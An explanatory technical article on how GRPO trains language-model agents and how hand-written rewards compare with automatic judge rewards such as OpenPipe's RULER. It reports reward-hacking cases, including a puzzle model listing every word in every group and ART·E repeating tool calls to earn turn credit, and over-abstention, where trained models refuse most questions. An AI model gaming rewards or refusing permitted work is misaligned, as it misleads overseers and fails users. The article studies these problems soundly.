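# Automatic Rewards for Training Language-Model Agents with GRPO, Compared with Hand-Written Reward Functions

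## How GRPO trains an agent from scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score. The training software adjusts the model to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the better-scored attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 to make a model better at mathematics. Developers now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results.

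GRPO needs a score for every attempt, and it works the same way wherever the score comes from. In mathematics, a short program can compare the final answer with a known one. Agent tasks often have no known answer, or have many acceptable ones. Developers can then use a hand-written reward, which is a scoring function people design for that one task, or an automatic reward, in which a language model supplies the scores or the criteria behind them. For example, RULER, an automatic reward OpenPipe released in July 2025, uses one language model to read several attempts at a task together and give each a number between 0 and 1. GRPO discards part of the information in the scores and magnifies another part, so knowing how it uses them helps in comparing the two kinds of reward.

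### An assistant that searches an inbox

OpenPipe's demonstration agent, ART·E, answers plain-language questions using the contents of an email inbox. The company's Kyle Corbitt presented it at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025. Suppose a user asks when a colleague's flight lands on Friday. The model receives its instructions and the question, writes a call to a search tool with a few keywords, and gets back a list of matching messages. It opens one, perhaps searches again with other words, and then writes an answer.

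*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard reinforcement learning terms for language-model agents. At step $t$ the agent sees a state $s_t$ (the question and everything that has happened since) and produces an action $a_t$, which is a stretch of text such as a tool call. The environment, here the mailbox with its search tool, returns a new state and a number $r_t$. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: instructions, model messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a rule that gives every possible next action a probability, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training changes. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the numbers $r_t$ along it. In many practical agent tasks, the paper notes, the environment reports only success or failure at the end, so the whole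 attempt receives a single number.

OpenPipe trained ART·E with its open-source library ART. *Agent Reinforcement Trainer* (Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as a loop between the developer's program and a training server. The developer's code runs the agent, and the library stores each message in a trajectory. When an attempt ends, one line of the developer's code attaches a reward, and this reward alone determines what counts as a good answer. The server receives the trajectories in groups, updates the model with GRPO and loads the new version for the next round of attempts.

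### One training step

In each training step, the current policy attempts the same question $G$ times, and these attempts form a group. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ. For example, a group for the flight question might contain three attempts. In attempt A, the assistant finds the airline's confirmation and gives the landing time. In attempt B, it gives the same time, but only after five paragraphs about the itinerary. In attempt C, it searches once, finds nothing and tells the user that no such email exists. A language model that scores attempts, called a judge, gives A, B and C scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

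GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt stands above or below its own group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the change is.

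GRPO subtracts the group's average score because a raw score is hard to interpret alone. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a question that usually defeats the model and poor on one that it usually gets right. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO descends from, handles this with a second network, the value model, which predicts from any point in an attempt how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, gave two reasons for dropping that network. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires substantial extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the score usually arrives only at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), while the value model has to predict accurately at every token. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group's average score. This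 requires more sampling, and Shao and colleagues drew 64 attempts for every question.

### The objective, with its two brakes

With the advantages in hand, the software changes $\theta$ so as to raise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

where

$$C_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\hat{A}_i\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if the advantage is positive or zero}\\ \hat{A}_i\,\max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if it is negative}\end{cases}$$

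The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tasks and over the groups that the policy samples for them. The first sum runs over the $G$ attempts in the group, and the second over the $L_i$ tokens that the model wrote in attempt $i$, so $t$ here counts tokens. The term $C_{i,t}$ carries the push from the advantage, and $D_{i,t}$ measures drift from the starting model. The ratio

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

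compares $p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}$, the probability of token $t$ under the policy now in training, with $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$, its probability under the old policy that produced the attempts. Both are probabilities given the task and everything earlier in the attempt. The ratio starts at 1. If a token's probability has grown by a tenth since the group was sampled, it stands at 1.1.

The first brake is clipping, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy based on one batch of attempts. When the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability increases the objective only until the ratio of its new to old probability reaches $1+\varepsilon$. When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping at $1-\varepsilon$. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives examples for the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token with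 probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the limit. A token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping does not restrict its rise. Clipping therefore protects the model's existing habits and slows the growth of rare behaviour, such as an unusually phrased search. To reduce this effect, DAPO sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 for the upper limit and 0.2 for the lower one.

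The effect of clipping depends on how many times the software updates the policy before sampling new attempts. With one update per batch, the old and current policies are identical when the update is computed, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. DeepSeekMath used this setup, and it is the default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the widely used training library TRL. DAPO made 16 updates per round of sampling, so clipping did affect its training.

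The second brake is the term $\beta D_{i,t}$, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The drift is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and Shao and colleagues estimate it token by token:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

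with both probabilities taken for the same token in the same context. The estimate is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability it comes to about 0.19, and if training has halved it, to about 0.31. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and in DeepSeekMath it was 0.04.

Many later systems leave the penalty out, and TRL now sets $\beta$ to 0 by default. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty served to keep the policy close to the kind of text that a learned reward model (a network trained to predict human or other preferences) scores accurately. A rule that compares a final answer with the correct one stays accurate however strange the policy's writing becomes, so the penalty is unnecessary. A language-model judge is more like the learned reward model than the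 rule, so the argument for dropping the penalty does not extend to judge-based rewards without separate evidence.

### What survives of the scores

The three flight attempts scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so the scores deviate from it by 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The squared deviations average 0.1067, and the square root of that, the population standard deviation, is 0.327. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

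Now suppose the judge penalizes the five paragraphs less and gives attempt B a score of 0.8. The attempts keep the same ranking, but the mean rises to 0.6, the standard deviation becomes 0.356, and the advantages become 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. Attempt B had no effect on the policy when it scored 0.5, but now the update reinforces it, including its long-windedness, two-thirds as strongly as attempt A. If the judge instead gives attempt B only 0.2, the update pushes the policy away from it.

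| Scores for A, B, C | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.84, 0.56, −1.40 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.40, −0.56, −0.84 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO's update depends on the relative spacing of the scores in a group, not on their absolute values. If a judge adds a constant $b$ to every score, the mean also rises by $b$, so each score's difference from the mean is unchanged. If it multiplies every score by a positive number $a$, the deviations and the standard deviation are both multiplied by $a$, which cancels. A judge that is uniformly generous, or that grades out of 10 instead of 1, therefore produces the same training. The common description of GRPO as using only the order of the attempts is inexact, because it leaves out spacing. For example, the documentation of OpenPipe's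 *RULER*, which uses the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three jokes of falling quality, states that "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values". Rankings alone would decide the update only if the software replaced the scores with ranks before computing the advantages.

The spacing of the scores in the middle of the group can therefore change how the policy is trained, even when a judge ranks every attempt correctly. The same is true of hand-written rewards. A developer who gives half a point for finding the right email and half a point for the right answer has chosen a spacing, whether or not they thought of it that way.

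Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of the population formula's $G$. In a group of three, this shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Equally spaced scores, for example, get advantages of 1, 0 and −1.

### Equal scores, and the best of a bad group

When all attempts in a group receive the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *AgentMath* (2025) does when training an agent to solve mathematics problems with tools. Every advantage is then zero, and the group's rewards have no effect on the policy.

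With pass-or-fail rewards this happens often. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how often. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is uniform with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

When the policy solves a task 50% of the time, all eight attempts in a group get the same score in less than 1% of cases. When it solves a task 5% of the time, the figure is 66%, nearly always because all eight attempts fail. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have uniform scores. They propose larger groups for hard tasks. To get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, a task with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts and a task with a 5% success rate needs 69.

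If a policy never succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from, however large the group. Liu, Guan and colleagues had this problem in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where an agent carries out multi-step experiments. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, started with a success rate near zero and stayed there despite extensive reinforcement learning. They had to train it on expert demonstrations first, so that some attempts would succeed and the rewards could differ.

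A judge that gives graded scores rarely produces exact ties, so GRPO can update the policy even when every attempt in a group fails. This helps on hard tasks, where partial progress is the only thing to reinforce. But the advantage formula also makes GRPO reinforce the best attempt in a group at full strength, even if that attempt is bad. Suppose all three flight attempts give a wrong landing time, and the judge scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, favouring the first because it is politely written. The advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, exactly as they were for the group that contained an excellent answer. A pass-or-fail check would have failed all three and left the policy unchanged. Similarly, GRPO makes the weakest of three good answers less likely. Scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 also give the same advantages, even if differences that small are only noise in the judge's scoring.

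### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Since 2025 researchers have proposed many changes to the formula, and two of them recur throughout the literature on agent training.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who object to both divisions in the original method. Dividing by the length $L_i$ spreads a failed attempt's penalty over its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token failure receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 100-token failure. The policy therefore drifts towards long failures. Among successful attempts, the same division favours short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small for those tasks. Dr. GRPO replaces the length with a constant and leaves out the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group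 mean.

The effect of the standard deviation is easy to overstate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, takes a group with seven successes and one failure and concludes that GRPO gives such nearly decided groups the most weight and evenly split groups hardly any. The lone failure does get a large advantage, −2.65, but the seven successes get only 0.38 each, while in a group split four to four every attempt gets 1 or −1. Bay and Yearick show what this amounts to for the policy as a whole. With $k$ successes out of $G$, and with clipping and the drift penalty set aside, the update equals

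$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the successful attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failed ones. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.33 for the group split seven to one and 0.5 for the even split, so the even split still moves the policy more if the contrast between good and bad attempts is similar. Under Dr. GRPO the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, or 0.11 against 0.25. Division by the standard deviation thus narrows the lead of contested tasks without reversing it.

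Without dividing by the standard deviation, graded judge scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 produce advantages of 0.02, 0 and −0.02, so a group of near-ties barely changes the policy. But the scale of the scores then matters, and a judge that uses only the range from 0.6 to 0.8 trains the policy more weakly than one that uses the whole range from 0 to 1, as Hugging Face warns in more general terms. TRL also offers a compromise that subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

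There is little evidence that Dr. GRPO reaches higher accuracy than standard GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test on school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter model and 80 training steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 0.526. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 0.01 is smaller than the 0.015 difference between its own two runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues mainly claim that their version saves tokens by stopping wrong answers from growing longer. Their training curves support this more modest claim.

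DAPO keeps the standard deviation but discards every group in which all attempts are right or all are wrong, sampling extra tasks until the batch is full. It also averages over all tokens in the group, so that a token counts the same in a long attempt as in a short one, and it penalises answers that run close to the length limit. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems in mathematics, *DAPO* reports 30% for plain GRPO and 50% for the full recipe with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. Discarding uniform groups was the last change added, and it raised the score by 8 points. Each change was tested on top of the earlier ones, so the gain from each may depend on the order. With automatic rewards, the filter can miss groups that contain only bad attempts, since three attempts with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would pass because their scores differ.

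### One score for many steps

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ in the objective has no token index, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. This simplification is tolerable for a short answer to a mathematics question, but an agent's trajectory may contain dozens of tool calls, which all get the same advantage too.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that GRPO is the same algorithm for a single reply and for a trajectory with many turns, with one adjustment. A trajectory also contains text returned by tools, so the software applies the update only to the tokens that the model wrote. In the inbox example, training changes how likely the assistant is to write a certain search query, but does not train it to reproduce the emails that the query returned.

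Suppose that in attempt A the assistant first searched for "airport", got 200 irrelevant messages, and only then searched for the airline's name. The attempt earned an advantage of 1.22, so the update makes both searches more likely, even though the first was useless. Over many groups, this error should partly cancel. Useless searches also appear in failed attempts, where the update makes them less likely, so the increases and decreases tend to offset each other. Searches that lead to the answer appear mostly in successful attempts. The cancellation takes many attempts, and more as trajectories grow longer. Training may never remove a habit that accompanies success without contributing to it, such as opening every email twice to be safe.

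Scores for parts of an attempt would help. DeepSeekMath already includes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. A good late step still raises the advantage of earlier tokens, but a bad early step no longer lowers the advantage of later ones. For agents that build machine-learning models, Zhou and colleagues reward intermediate milestones, so an attempt that falls short of the goal can still earn some reward. Both approaches require whoever supplies the reward to define progress as well as success.

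Long trajectories also make scores slow to obtain, because every attempt in the group has to finish before GRPO can compute any advantages. Zhou and colleagues report that running code once took nearly 200 seconds on standard machine-learning tasks, which made this kind of training impractical until they cut the time to under 15 seconds with tiny artificial datasets. Searching an inbox is far quicker, so scoring takes a larger share of the total time if a language model does it, though scoring with a simple program still takes negligible time.

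### Where a score can come from

DeepSeek's researchers trained a reward model for the first GRPO runs. DAPO uses a rule that gives 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. (By the arithmetic above, rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages.) TRL accepts either a reward model or any function that returns a number, and ART accepts whatever number the developer's code attaches to the trajectory.

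That leaves many ways to score an agent such as the inbox assistant. People can write a function that compares the answer with a reference answer, runs a test or counts the searches. The function may call a language model for one narrow check, such as whether two phrasings of a landing time mean the same thing. A judge can score each attempt alone, compare two at a time, or read the whole group at once, as in RULER. A language model can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge then applies to each attempt. A language model can also write the scoring program itself, which then scores the attempts without a judge.

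## Reward functions written by hand

To write a reward function for a task, developers have to decide what counts as a good attempt and how to check for it. For its inbox assistant ART·E, OpenPipe needed to check whether answers to questions about a person's email were correct. It had no dataset of inboxes with questions and correct answers, so it made one first.

### How OpenPipe scored ART·E

The emails came from Enron, an energy company. Investigations into its fraud made about 500,000 of its messages public. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) says the team gave a language model 20 emails at a time and asked for questions a user might realistically ask, along with the answers found in those emails. (Corbitt names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, while OpenPipe's written account names GPT-4.1.) According to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of that written account, the model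 also rated how realistic each question was, and the team used the ratings to drop questions no user would ask. The finished set had about 4,000 questions, drawn from 20 inboxes for training and 8 for testing.

In training, a judge received the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decided whether the agent was right. The team had to revise the judge several times before it correctly distinguished answers that differed from the reference only in wording from answers that differed in meaning.

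The team then added about eight small terms to the judge's verdict. One gave a little extra credit for using fewer turns, since a shorter search is cheaper and faster. Another made a wrong answer score much lower than an admission that the agent could not find the answer. The team also tried partial credit for finding the right email in a search and for opening it. ZenML reports that the partial credit did not speed up training, probably because the model already answered correctly often enough to learn from the final result.

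ART·E is a trained version of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. Corbitt says training it took about $80 of GPU time and a week's work by an engineer with considerable experience of reinforcement learning. The $80 covers one training run, and the team did 15 while tuning the settings. The company says ART·E answered 96% of the test questions correctly, against 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best model it tested without further training in 2025. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3, $8 with the smaller o4-mini and roughly a tenth of the o4-mini price with ART·E.

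The comparison favours ART·E because it had trained on thousands of questions of the same kind, while o3 had not, and because the check that measured accuracy was also the main term of ART·E's reward. Part of the gap may therefore come from ART·E learning to phrase answers in ways the judge accepts. Still, the recipe has worked for a developer outside the company, whose blog post, *Training an Agent with Reinforcement Learning*, applies it to questions about code repositories. Training raised a model's score from about 50% to 86% for about $90, though the later score comes from questions used in training.

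### A judge inside a hand-written reward

A language model wrote ART·E's questions and reference answers, and a language model graded the attempts. People chose what to measure, wrote the judge's instructions, added the extra reward terms and set the weights. ART·E's reward therefore differs from automatic rewards in degree, depending on how much the judge has to decide. ART·E's judge only has to check whether two short statements agree, for example about a landing time. Without a reference answer, it would also have to work out what the inbox contains and what makes one attempt better than another. OpenPipe has since moved the same agent toward automatic rewards by using RULER in the current email notebook in *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*.

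Even a narrow check can accept wrong answers. In the code-repository project, some early questions named the functions that the answer should mention. The agent often just recited those names, and the judge marked the answer correct even when its meaning differed from the reference. The developer found this by reading the attempts and fixed it by removing the names from the questions.

### How the weights set the agent's behaviour

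The term for "I don't know" shows how directly a number in the reward becomes a habit of the agent. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. (These values are illustrative and are not OpenPipe's.) If the agent's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is above 50%. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, the average is $p-\lambda(1-p)$, and answering pays only if

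$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 3 moves the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 moves it to 90%. With no penalty, a guess never does worse than abstaining. A developer who wants a threshold of $t$ can set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$, a formula given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If abstaining earns $a$, the threshold becomes $(\lambda+a)/(1+\lambda)$, so a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" with a penalty of 1 gives the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining.

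In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards in GRPO. The three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The two-level reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, both get −1 under the two-level reward, so neither gets an advantage. Under the three-level reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

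| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-level reward reduced right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points. If a right answer is worth 1, this is a net gain whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27.

An agent can also learn to abstain too much. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) reports that one problem Shopify had in training its assistant Sidekick was a model that explained why it could not help instead of attempting difficult tasks. In Wei and colleagues' hardest test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no documents to consult and answered 7.9% of questions correctly before training. After training, it abstained on 91% and answered 3.6% correctly. The reward favours refusing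 almost everything when the model can answer so few questions correctly, but training also cut its correct answers by more than half.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a slide can continue until the model stops answering altogether. If answering every question would lose points on average, the model can become less likely to answer any question, including those it would get right. The gradients of the reward and the drift penalty are both multiplied by $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability of answering, so both shrink towards zero as $s$ does. The penalty therefore loses its effect just when it is needed to hold the model near its starting point. Their proof covers a simplified model in which all questions share one limited signal of confidence. In experiments, a real model with 1.5 billion parameters took no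 more than ten updates to stop answering questions it could still solve.

A model can be trained to always answer and state its confidence, so that a program can withhold answers below a confidence threshold once the system is in use. The developer can then change the threshold without retraining the model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to report confidence by subtracting a Brier penalty, $(c-y)^2$, from the reward for correctness, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is lowest at $c=p$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward.

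### What GRPO does to the weights

The formula for the threshold assumes that the agent maximises its average reward, but GRPO first divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, for example, a larger penalty only rescales the scores, so the advantages do not change. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

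In a group of four with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of 0.30 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and 0.70 if it is 3. The update therefore encourages abstaining more than twice as strongly with the larger penalty. Small groups will often lack one of these outcomes, and OpenPipe trained ART·E with four attempts per question.

Che and colleagues analyze the case where answers have become so rare that a group of $G$ attempts holds at most one, and the rest are abstentions. The advantage of that answer is $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, and the confidence threshold for answering returns to 50%. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 intends the agent to answer only above 82% confidence, but when answers are this rare, GRPO also encourages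 answers between 50% and 82%. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the intended threshold.

Small bonuses have the opposite problem, because GRPO can magnify them. Suppose a right answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.01 for every turn fewer than ten. Three attempts find the right answer in 3, 4 and 5 turns, and a fourth gets it wrong and earns 0. The advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and −1.73, so the number of turns hardly matters. If the fourth attempt is also right, but takes 6 turns, the advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These differences come entirely from the bonus, and GRPO now discourages the slowest right answer as strongly as it encourages the fastest.

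This fits what OpenPipe saw. ART·E's average number of turns first rose above six, while the model was still learning to find answers, and later fell below that of every untrained model in the comparison. A developer also has to keep wrong answers from earning the bonus. Otherwise, a group in which every attempt failed would train the agent to fail in fewer turns.

### Checks that need no judge

Many agent tasks leave a result that a program can inspect. A final-state check tests the environment when the attempt ends, for example whether the file is in the right folder or the booking exists in the database, regardless of the steps the agent took. *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes an agent for file tasks that gets its reward only at the last turn, when the environment can confirm success. In one attempt, the agent looks for a tool to rename a file, finds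 none and uses the tool for moving files instead. A final-state check accepts this, whereas a reward that compared the tool calls with a reference solution would mark it as an error.

Such a check needs access to the environment as well as the agent's text, because the text alone doesn't show whether the agent moved a file or only claimed to. The *reward system* documentation for AgentFly, a library for training agents, separates reward functions that use no outside resources from those that can use the environment.

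When the agent's product is code, developers can use unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The benchmark Terminal-Bench tests whole tasks in a similar way. RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* explains that it puts the agent in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and runs verification tests. For database queries, the reward function can run the query and check the result. Scale AI's *scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* reports 46.9% accuracy by this measure for an agent trained with checkable rewards, compared with 21.9% for the best model without such training. These are the company's own figures. Such tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so code can pass them all and still be wrong in other cases.

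A format reward checks whether the agent's output has the required form. In an example from Bespoke Labs' *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with Reinforcement Learning*, the agent writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its tool call between another, with the call as a structured list of the tool's name and arguments. A program can check that the tags are present, the list can be read, the tool exists and no required argument is missing. These checks matter because software cannot run a call it cannot read. They do not establish that the call is correct, since a correctly formatted flight booking may still be for the wrong day.

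The extraction task in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* shows how such checks can be combined. The agent reads a military press release from Afghanistan and fills in fields such as the date, the province and the number of people detained. If the output is not valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, the function returns 0. This check is a gate, because nothing else in the answer can make up for failing it. Otherwise the reward is the fraction of fields that match the reference, so three correct fields out of four give a reward of 0.75. A developer who thinks an invented value is worse than a blank has to add a penalty for it.

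The reference answers also contain mistakes. In 197 of the 4,822 records, the province of Paktia appears as "paktya", so an exact comparison marks the usual spelling wrong. This has no effect on training when every attempt in a group uses the usual spelling, because they all lose the same credit, but if one attempt writes "paktya", GRPO reinforces the misspelling. The author handles this with a table of known variants and a separate check that the province is on a list of real ones. Even when the references are correct, rule-based checkers reject some correct answers because of how the agent writes them.

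### What the code leaves out

A hand-written reward function checks only the conditions its author included, so a model can learn to earn reward by exploiting a missing one. An engineer at OpenPipe trained a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The reward stayed low until about step 40, then shot up because the model was putting every word into every category. The checker looked for the right words in each category but didn't count the words, so this answer got full marks. Corbitt recalls that the engineer thought the model had solved the game.

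In an early experiment with ART·E, OpenPipe gave partial credit for taking more turns, hoping the agent would explore the inbox more thoroughly. ZenML reports that the agent learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the limit. The code counted turns correctly, but turns were a poor measure of exploration.

Sometimes the exploit also stops the model from learning. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train a small model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance between the output's length and 20, and did not depend on the content. The model ended up filling its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. This probably raised the reward, because 256 tokens of digits take up far fewer characters than 256 tokens of English. But every output now had the same length and therefore the same reward, so the model could not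 learn that a shorter output would score better.

Rewarding format alone can severely weaken an ability that the model already had. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 school mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and rewarded only for putting a final answer between the requested tags. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by the last number in the output, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of that fall happened by step 20, when format compliance was 0.967 and accuracy was 0.060. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct, and once nearly all outputs had the right format, there was little difference in reward between attempts for the model to learn from.

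Rewarding accuracy alone had a similar but milder effect. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but format compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. Weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3 improved both, raising accuracy to 0.325 and format compliance to 0.838. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model, so the exact figures could easily differ in another run. The collapse under the format-only reward is too large and steady to be measurement noise, though a larger model might keep more of its ability.

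### What the code offers in return

A check written as code takes almost no compute to run. ART·E's training used 48 attempts per update, and the judge had to read an answer from each one. A function that compares fields or counts words can score the same batch without calling a model, which also makes it practical to rescore every attempt whenever the developer changes a weight.

A reward program that depends only on the recorded attempt also gives that attempt the same score every time. Two attempts that meet the same conditions tie exactly, so GRPO has no scoring noise to magnify. A final-state check or a unit test is repeatable only if the environment is, and a slow server or a test that depends on the time of day can add noise.

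Finally, people can read the code. At OpenPipe, the rising reward curve hid the false success, and someone discovered it only by reading the model's puzzle answers. The cause was a missing condition in the reward function, and counting the words in each category would fix it. The developer can run the corrected function on the saved attempts and see exactly which scores change before training again.

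## One judge scoring a whole group: RULER

OpenPipe's original reward for training ART·E required a reference answer for every question, a judge that took several rounds of revision, and about eight extra terms. With RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards), the company tried to make most of that work unnecessary. Kyle Corbitt announced it on the forum Hacker News on 11 July 2025 in *Show HN* (kcorbitt, 2025), calling it a drop-in reward function that works across different tasks.

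### From attempts to rewards

The agent attempts a task several times, as GRPO already requires. Every attempt opens with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the agent) and the same request. RULER puts all the attempts into a single prompt for the judge and includes the shared opening only once. The judge returns an explanation and a score from 0 to 1 for each attempt, and the software stores the scores as the rewards.

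OpenPipe illustrates this with a toy example. The system prompt tells the model that it is a comedy writer who should produce funny jokes on a given topic, and the user asks for one about computers. The judge is OpenAI's o3.

| Reply | Gist of the judge's explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Computers never get invited to parties because they always crash. Have you tried turning them off and on again? | Connects crashes with social life and adds a familiar tech-support line | 0.9 |
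| What do you call a computer that doesn't work? Broken. | On topic and a pun, but simple and without depth | 0.5 |
| I don't really know jokes about computers, but the sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering. | Gives an unrelated fact instead of a joke | 0.1 |

In each entry, the judge writes its explanation before the score. The explanation can be wrong even when the score is sensible. For example, "broken" is not a pun, though few people would object to its place in the middle. A debug setting prints the explanations, so a developer can see what the judge is responding to before the agent has learned much from the scores.

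The developer can also run the scoring on plain lists of messages, without training anything. This lets them try the judge on saved conversations before training.

### Where the criteria come from

The joke example doesn't define "funny". The judge infers the goal from the system prompt and applies a rubric. The default rubric is a general one based on how well each attempt achieved its goal. OpenPipe recommends it for most tasks, but a developer can replace it with a few sentences. The documentation's sample rubric favours concise replies, penalises emojis and informal language, and rewards citing sources.

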